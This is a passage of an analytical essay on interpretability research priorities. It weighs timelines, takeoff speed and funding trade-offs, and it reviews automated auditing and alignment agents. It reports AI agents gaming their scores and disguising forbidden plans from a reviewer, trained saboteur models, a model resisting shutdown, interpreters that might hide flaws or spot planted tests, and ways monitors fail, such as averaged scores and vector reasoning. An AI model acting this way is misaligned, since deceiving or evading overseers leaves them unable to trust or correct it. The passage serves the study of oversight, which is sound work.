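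### What each justification needs

Few researchers have published estimates of how much time their justification requires, so the table below relies heavily on inference. A dagger (†) marks each entry that no source states.

| Justification | Time it probably needs | Who says so | AI in 2–5 years | AI in 10 years | AI in 20 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Some use now, more within 6–18 months | Lindsey | Survives† | Survives† | Survives, with new tools for new models† |
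| Detecting deception | Most problems by 2027; a reliable scan in 5–10 years from 2025 | Amodei | Survives as one imperfect check among several† | Survives if Amodei is right† | Survives† |
| Verification | Longer than competition will allow | Nanda, to Wiblin | Fails in its strong form† | Doubtful† | Possible† |
| Forecasting | Five years or more for a frontier model's new abilities† | No published estimate | Mostly fails† | May help with later models† | Survives, and could guide decades of funding† |
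| Shaping training | A few years for narrow faults, unknown for scheming† | No published estimate | Survives for narrow faults† | Survives for narrow faults, uncertain for scheming† | Uncertain for scheming† |
| Learning from the model | Some scientific use now; replacing agents depends on restraint more than time† | No published estimate | Survives only as science† | Survives only as science† | Could replace some agents if companies hold back† |

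Verification's rank depends most on the length of timelines. With 30 years, someone could defend it as the best of the six justifications, since it is the only one that aims to give grounds for trusting a model whose behaviour proves nothing. With four years, its strong form drops out of the ranking, because inspecting only half of a model would reassure hardly anyone. Detection needs many of the same tools but keeps much of its value, because a detector is useful even if it misses half of all deceptive models. A modest form of verification is still feasible on short timelines, since a developer could use a model's internals to check one claim in a safety case, such as that the model did not recognise a particular test.

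Debugging ranks high whether timelines are short or long. If dangerous AI arrives soon, it may closely resemble the models people are debugging now. If it arrives late, the reason Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown will no longer matter in 2050, and the benefit will come from what investigators learned about how to investigate models.

Microscope AI ranks about the same whether timelines are short or long. Companies are already deploying agents, and though a longer timeline would give people better interpretability tools, it wouldn't give companies a reason to stop.

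### A choice between two projects

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects, and neither helps unless it is ready before advanced AI arrives. Project A, which might be a better probe for monitoring, will be ready in one year and will cut the risk from advanced AI by 10%. Project B, which might be near-complete reverse-engineering, needs ten years and has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, it would cut the risk by 60%.

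Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI arrives after year one, and call the chance that it arrives after year ten $p$. The expected cuts in risk are

$$A = 0.95 \times 10\% = 9.5\% \qquad B = p \times 0.2 \times 60\% = 12\% \times p$$

B has the larger expected cut only if $p$ exceeds $9.5/12$, or about 79%. If B's chance of success is 50% instead of 20%, its expected cut is $30\% \times p$, and $p$ only has to exceed about 32%.

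Metaculus's 2026 forecast of October 2032 implies less than an even chance that the first general AI system arrives after 2036. On that forecast, B loses if its chance of success is 20% but could win if it is 50%. The 2026 forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implies at least a 60% chance that the system arrives after 2036. On that forecast, B wins comfortably at 50% and could win or lose at 20%. So people who seem to disagree about timelines may actually disagree about whether ambitious interpretability can work. If Cammarata's result persuaded the funder to raise their estimate of B's chance of success from 20% to 50%, it would affect the funder's choice as much as moving the expected date of AGI by many years.

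The example makes B look worse than it is in one way, because it assumes that ten years of failed work produce nothing. Interpretability researchers took up sparse autoencoders hoping to understand networks thoroughly. Nobody has managed that, but auditors have found some uses for the autoencoders.

### What a distant date does to present work

The 2021 essay on transparency argued that safety research done today is probably worth less if timelines are long, because people working decades ahead can't see clearly which systems and problems will matter. It called this a nearsightedness penalty. For example, a probe built for a 2026 language model may be useless on whatever replaces language models.

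In the example, suppose the penalty halves A's value if AI arrives after year ten. B then needs a $p$ of only 56% to outrank A, or 27% with the better chance of success. The penalty could also reduce B's value, if the researchers spend ten years on a kind of network that companies abandon in year seven. Google DeepMind thinks superposition is a reasonable topic for anyone worried about this, since it has stayed relevant for years and across different network designs.

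Long timelines also give funders more chances to choose. If AI is 20 years away, an up-to-date version of a quick project can still be built in year 18, but a slow project started that late wouldn't finish in time. Patient funders therefore have a reason to start slow projects first, even if a quick project would look better in a single comparison.

The essay drew a different lesson from the penalty. If the value of present work depends so heavily on the date, finding out the date is valuable in itself, and its author hoped interpretability would help. The example shows how valuable a perfect forecast would be. Take $p$ as 50% and B's chance of success as 50%. Without a forecast the funder should choose B, for an expected cut of 15%. With one, the funder chooses B when AI will arrive after year ten and A when it will arrive sooner:

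$$0.5 \times 30\% + 0.45 \times 10\% = 19.5\%$$

The 0.45 is the chance that AI arrives between years one and ten. The forecast is worth an extra 4.5 points, nearly half as much as project A. But a funder already 90% sure that AI is more than ten years away would gain only half a point, from 27% to 27.5%. So forecasting matters most to people who are unsure of the date. The forecasts of 2026 suggest that people should be unsure, which is a good argument for forecasting. But interpretability has so far contributed little to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A funder who wanted a forecast would do better to pay for more surveys and measurements of trends.

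### Why near dates might deserve extra weight

Google DeepMind gives extra weight to timelines of two to five years because it thinks those scenarios are the most important to influence. Each useful piece of work should matter more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have prepared for it. By 2050, thousands of researchers not yet in the field will have had time to help.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is four times as high if AI arrives within ten years as it is if AI arrives later. Cutting the risk by 10% then prevents four times as much harm in the early case. The table shows how high $p$ has to be for B to rank higher under this assumption and the earlier ones.

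| Assumption | B has a 20% chance of success | B has a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 79% | 32% |
| A is worth half as much if AI arrives after year ten | 56% | 27% |
| The risk is four times as high if AI arrives within ten years | 90% | 63% |

Under the last assumption, a funder who thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving after year ten would choose A, even in the more promising case for B.

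This reply is persuasive if quick projects can cut the risk in the early case, which Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt. If aligning a powerful model takes a mature science that nobody could build in four years, a better probe might cut the risk by far less than 10%, and the years after 2040 would be when research could still make a difference. The extra weight should go to the cases where work does the most good, which are not always the most dangerous ones.

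### Buying time

All of this assumes the date is fixed, but companies and governments could change it. In 2025 Amodei was "quite skeptical" that companies would slow down to reduce risk, even within democratic countries, because AI was worth so much money. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger would make a slowdown just barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence.

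He was too pessimistic about slowdowns, and so far he has been wrong about where the evidence would come from. In September 2026, after models broke into real systems, he called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. At the end of November, he still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but was convinced that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

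Anthropic put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay is meant to help safety research. Six weeks could be enough to repeat an audit or finish an investigation, but it is only about 1% of a ten-year project.

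Amodei also wants a law that would control the pace of development. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), a Russian-language report, the law would require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. If a company would otherwise train a new generation every six months, ten generations would take between 6.6 and 7.5 years instead of five. That could be enough time for work that needs six or seven years, but not for project B.

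A delay helps a slow project only if AI would otherwise have arrived just before the project finished. If years nine and ten in the invented example each carry a 5% chance that AI arrives, a two-year delay would raise $p$ by ten points. A funder who started at 70% would move to 80%, just past the 79% required to choose B, while a funder who started at 40% would still choose A.

The time available may also be shorter than Amodei hoped. In 2025 he thought that well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, but Mathur reports that the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months. A company that slows down alone also loses its lead over its nearest rivals first. Anthropic had already dropped a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company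 gave competition as its reason. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too.

The delays of 2026 were short. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and by early December GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. A gap of that length suits debugging, since investigators can use it to find out what went wrong with the shelved model. Verification would need a delay of years, and competitors would all have to agree to it.

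Still, a month gained late is probably worth more to interpretability than a month gained early. Researchers would spend it studying models much closer to the dangerous ones, so the nearsightedness penalty would be small. They might also have AI systems to do much of the work, and could then finish in a few months what would take several years today.

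## Sudden or gradual progress, and AI systems that do the interpretability work

Even after thirty years of research, developers could be unprepared if AI went from harmless to dangerous in one step, because they would never have practised on anything like the dangerous system.

### What gradual progress gives researchers

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and they treat takeoff separately from timelines. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, but they also rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general abilities won't jump while inputs such as computing power grow gradually. If that holds, developers can try their methods on each generation of models and correct those methods before the next.

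Suppose a detector that works on one generation of AI has an 80% chance of working, unchanged, on the next. If researchers repair it after every failure, it has an 80% chance of working on each new generation. If AI advances five generations at once, researchers can't repair the detector along the way, and the chance that it still works is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

Researchers can repair a detector only if they notice that it has failed, so they would have to plant known flaws in each new generation of models and check that the detector still finds them. Practice helps more directly with debugging, because investigators start from misbehaviour they can see.

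Gradual progress therefore favours debugging most, followed by detection and shaping training, which also improve through trial and error. It helps forecasting too, since researchers can test a warning sign from one generation on the next. A sudden jump makes verification more valuable, because the developer would need reasons for trust that don't depend on practice, and it makes a forecast of the jump extremely valuable. Verification and forecasting, however, have produced the fewest results so far on frontier models. The case for ambitious research is stronger if progress is sudden than if it is gradual, since a principle that holds for networks in general is more likely to carry over to a strange new system than a probe trained on an old one.

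A jump might also give one developer the long lead that Hubinger thought could allow microscope AI to last. The developer would still have to choose to use its lead for microscope AI.

Gradual progress can still be fast. Shah and colleagues assume no limit on how fast AI improves in calendar time, because AI systems might automate AI research and speed it up. If researchers need six months to adapt their tools to each new generation, and the gaps between generations shrink from six months to three months to six weeks, they will finish before the next generation arrives only the first time, even though each improvement is modest. Shah and colleagues therefore say AI may have to take on more of the safety work. Anthropic raises the same problem in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), pointing out that frontier models now help develop their successors.

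### Olah's curve

How useful the intermediate models are also depends on how easy they are to interpret. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a curve showing how Olah expected this to change as models become more capable. Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to interpret. Larger ones are harder because, on Olah's theory, they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Still more capable models have crisper concepts. For example, Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until about human level, after which models would use concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

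If takeoff is gradual, interpretability would work best on models near human level, when developers would be deciding how far to trust them with important work. That would be useful even if the tools failed soon afterwards. After a sudden jump, the first dangerous system might already be past the level where interpretability works best. Hubinger suspects that the decline beyond that level only reflects the limits of a human reader, and that people assisted by AI might still understand more capable models.

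Olah has since said that he drew the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He has also suggested other reasons why some later image models are easier to interpret, for instance that they may have trained on harder data and overfitted less.

The evidence for the rising part is poor. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used human participants to test nine vision models whose accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. It found little or no difference in interpretability, and the newest models were less interpretable than the oldest, GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the model Olah gave as his example, so the trend seems to have stopped there.

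The evidence from language models looks no better. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* records an exchange in which Nanda doubts that the curve applies to language, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The other person replies that large models may still be in the confused stretch. That could be true, but it lets the curve fit almost any result. If models get harder to interpret, they are in the valley; if they get easier, they are leaving it; and if they get harder again, their concepts are becoming alien.

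OpenAI tested explanations on a larger scale in 2023, when it had GPT-4 write one for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Researchers scored each explanation by having a model use it to predict the neuron's activity, then comparing the prediction with the real activity. The method worked worse on larger models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, perhaps partly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. But more capable explainer models got higher scores, and people still did better than GPT-4, so part of the decline may be due to the explainer's limitations.

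The most favorable evidence for the curve comes from models designed to have interpretable representations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that four measures of these models' interpretability improved as computing power increased over three orders of magnitude. This result supports deliberate design more than it supports Olah's conjecture, which is about ordinary training.

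The chess experiment with AlphaZero shows that people can learn some alien concepts, meaning ideas that are missing from human play. But *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) filtered the concepts for teachability, so it is hard to say what share of AlphaZero's concepts a grandmaster could learn. A developer shouldn't count on models becoming easier to read as they approach human level, or assume that everything beyond that level is unreadable.

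### Reasoning in vectors

Even if AI abilities rise smoothly, a change in design could suddenly break interpretability methods. A latent reasoning model feeds a vector, rather than a word or word fragment, back into the network after each pass. Choosing among 100,000 fragments conveys at most about 17 bits of information ($\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$), while a vector of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 64,000 bits. No model could use all that capacity reliably, but companies have an obvious reason to want some of it.

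If a company made this change and its next model scored a few points higher on the usual tests, a graph of capabilities would show nothing odd. But a monitor that reads the chain of thought would have nothing to read, and investigators could no longer cut the reasoning between two sentences and rerun it. Anthropic's investigators, who trusted written reasoning more than their white-box tools when they studied the 2026 incidents, would lose some of their best evidence.

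Tools that read activations could still work in principle, but researchers would have to retrain and retest them. One obstacle to tracing influence between steps might disappear, because gradients can pass through vectors that go directly from one step to the next, but not through a random choice of word.

Shah and colleagues concentrate on safeguards that fit present training methods, so that developers can apply them quickly. That makes sense if AI may arrive by 2030, but a change like this could make the safeguards fail. A developer could reduce that risk before changing its main model by training a small word-based model and a small vector-based one, planting the same flaws in both, and checking which tools stop working.

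### What AI auditors and researchers have done

Olah thinks of interpretability as turning a network back into code that people can read. He accepts that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. A person reading 1,000 lines every working day would need about 120 years to finish 30 million. So even people who think full understanding is possible have a reason to want AI to do much of the work.

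In July 2025 Anthropic described three AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The investigator looks for a model's hidden goal, the evaluation agent builds a test for a behaviour a researcher names, and the red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying. Anthropic tested all three on models with planted behaviours.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign ones. The automated auditor Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

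In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to fix faults in models rather than find them. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion weights. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any result, and train the model for about 30 minutes.

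| System | Main result | Did it use internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs | Yes, along with chat and a search of training data |
| Evaluation agent | Its tests told models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs | Anthropic mentions no such tools |
| Red-teaming agent | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours | Anthropic mentions no such tools |
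| Petri, in the sabotage audit | Exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs alone; Bowman found all 3 using its transcripts | No |
| Automated alignment researchers | Reduced all ten faults | Some methods did, but behaviour alone decided success |

Anthropic says interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to the investigator's successes. This supports white-box tools more than AuditBench does, where an agent did best with black-box tools, but the evidence comes from a single planted goal. Anthropic had also used the same game while developing the investigator. Human teams had done better at that game. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that three out of four found the goal.

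Petri failed in the sabotage audit mostly because averaging hid the incriminating transcripts, which it had usually scored correctly. If 20 transcripts out of 2,100 scored 10 and the rest scored 2, the average would rise only from 2 to about 2.08. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues note that Petri would have found the saboteurs on its own if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

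### How much the automated researchers achieved

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed on a benchmark:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a low score to a method that does poorly on any one of them. A method that closed 64%, 27% and 8% of the gaps on three benchmarks would score 24%, compared with an ordinary average of 33%. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

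Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. The comparison favors the agents because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical random error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. That is far too little to explain the difference on deception, but Chen and colleagues are right not to treat this as a direct comparison.

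The agents were also improving scores on MASK, the honesty benchmark that can count roleplay as lying, so a model could have gained points by refusing to roleplay. Scores on other tests also rose, so such refusals are unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

About 24% of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed included activation steering. Nobody had to explain why a model misbehaved, and nobody checked its internals to see whether the cause was gone. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can do some alignment research, but little evidence about whether it can do interpretability. It also gives critics of debugging a new argument, since automated trial and error may fix many faults before anyone has diagnosed them.

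In another experiment relevant to takeoff, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. So a weaker model may be able to help align its successor, though the audit tested only behaviour.

Agents have made some progress on interpretability. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose competing explanations of a feature and write prompts to distinguish between them. The agent's explanations were better than labels produced in one attempt, and it left a record that people can inspect.

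### Leave the work to later AI, or prepare to check it

One conclusion is that people should leave laborious interpretability work to later systems. Labeling every neuron in GPT-2 would have taken a person about 13 working years at five minutes per neuron. GPT-4 did it in 2023, though not very well. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one of their agents at about \$4 an hour, compared with the \$150 an hour they paid human researchers.

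This plan needs a period in which AI is good enough to do the research but not yet dangerous. A sudden jump might leave no such period. Rapid but continuous progress would leave a short one, in which the same systems would also speed up capabilities research. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may then fall behind, because capabilities are easier to measure and the worst faults may appear only over days of work.

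The other conclusion is that researchers should build methods and tests now so that they can check what AI produces later. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that already had benchmarks, and admit that without a benchmark, their agents would have no target to optimize for. An agent asked to build a detector for strategic deception would have this problem, because researchers don't have a set of confirmed examples to score the detector on.

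Another of their experiments shows why researchers have to set up the tests before the agents start. Agents spent a week trying to fix ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion weights. Their highest-scoring attempt got 48, while the best attempt that the researchers accepted got 22. But the higher-scoring attempt had also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers rejected it because they had expected this shortcut and set up a check for it in advance.

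The two conclusions are more compatible than they first appear. Researchers can probably put off labelling neurons by hand, but they shouldn't delay planting flaws in models, preparing benign models for comparison or measuring how often a tool is wrong. An AI system's answers are of little use until somebody can check them against known right answers.

### When the interpreter may be misaligned

An AI interpreter can mislead people by accident, as METR's AI analyst did when it adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Treutlein and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a model makes the next generation of models less safe by deliberately putting bugs into safety research or designing flawed experiments. An interpreter with such aims could describe a dangerous feature as harmless.

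Nobody has shown a model doing this in real interpretability work, but Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same model, hoping for a lucky score. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The agents, the reviewer and the model that confirmed the cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the count includes only cheating that the model recognised and reported in copies of itself.

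Using an unrelated model to interpret a suspect model would help, but its explanations may be less accurate than the suspect model's own. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained to explain its own computations generally explained them better than a different model trained to do the same, even a significantly more capable one.

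Researchers can make an interpreter's reports easier to test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the text must carry much of the information. But readers may still misunderstand the text, and some of its statements may be false.

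The scoring needs checking too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a simple control in which researchers train one scorer to predict a feature's activity from an explanation and a passage of text, and another with the explanation left blank. If the second scorer does almost as well, a high score is weak evidence that the explanation is good.

Developers could also mix models with known flaws into an interpreter's ordinary work. An interpreter that hid 10% of the flaws it found would hide at least one of 30 planted flaws about 96% of the time:

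$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

An honest interpreter would also miss some planted flaws, so the developer would need to know its usual error rate. The calculation fails completely if the interpreter can tell planted flaws from real ones, which would be another case of evaluation awareness, in the auditor.

Reports from an AI interpreter are safest to accept when people can confirm them. If the interpreter says that a certain circuit makes a model close long lists incorrectly, researchers can test the model on long lists. A dishonest interpreter can't make a false prediction come true in an experiment it doesn't control, but it can leave out the most important finding even if everything it reports is true. AI interpreters are therefore much easier to trust for debugging, where people can test the proposed cause, than for verification, where the most important report is that there was nothing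 to find.
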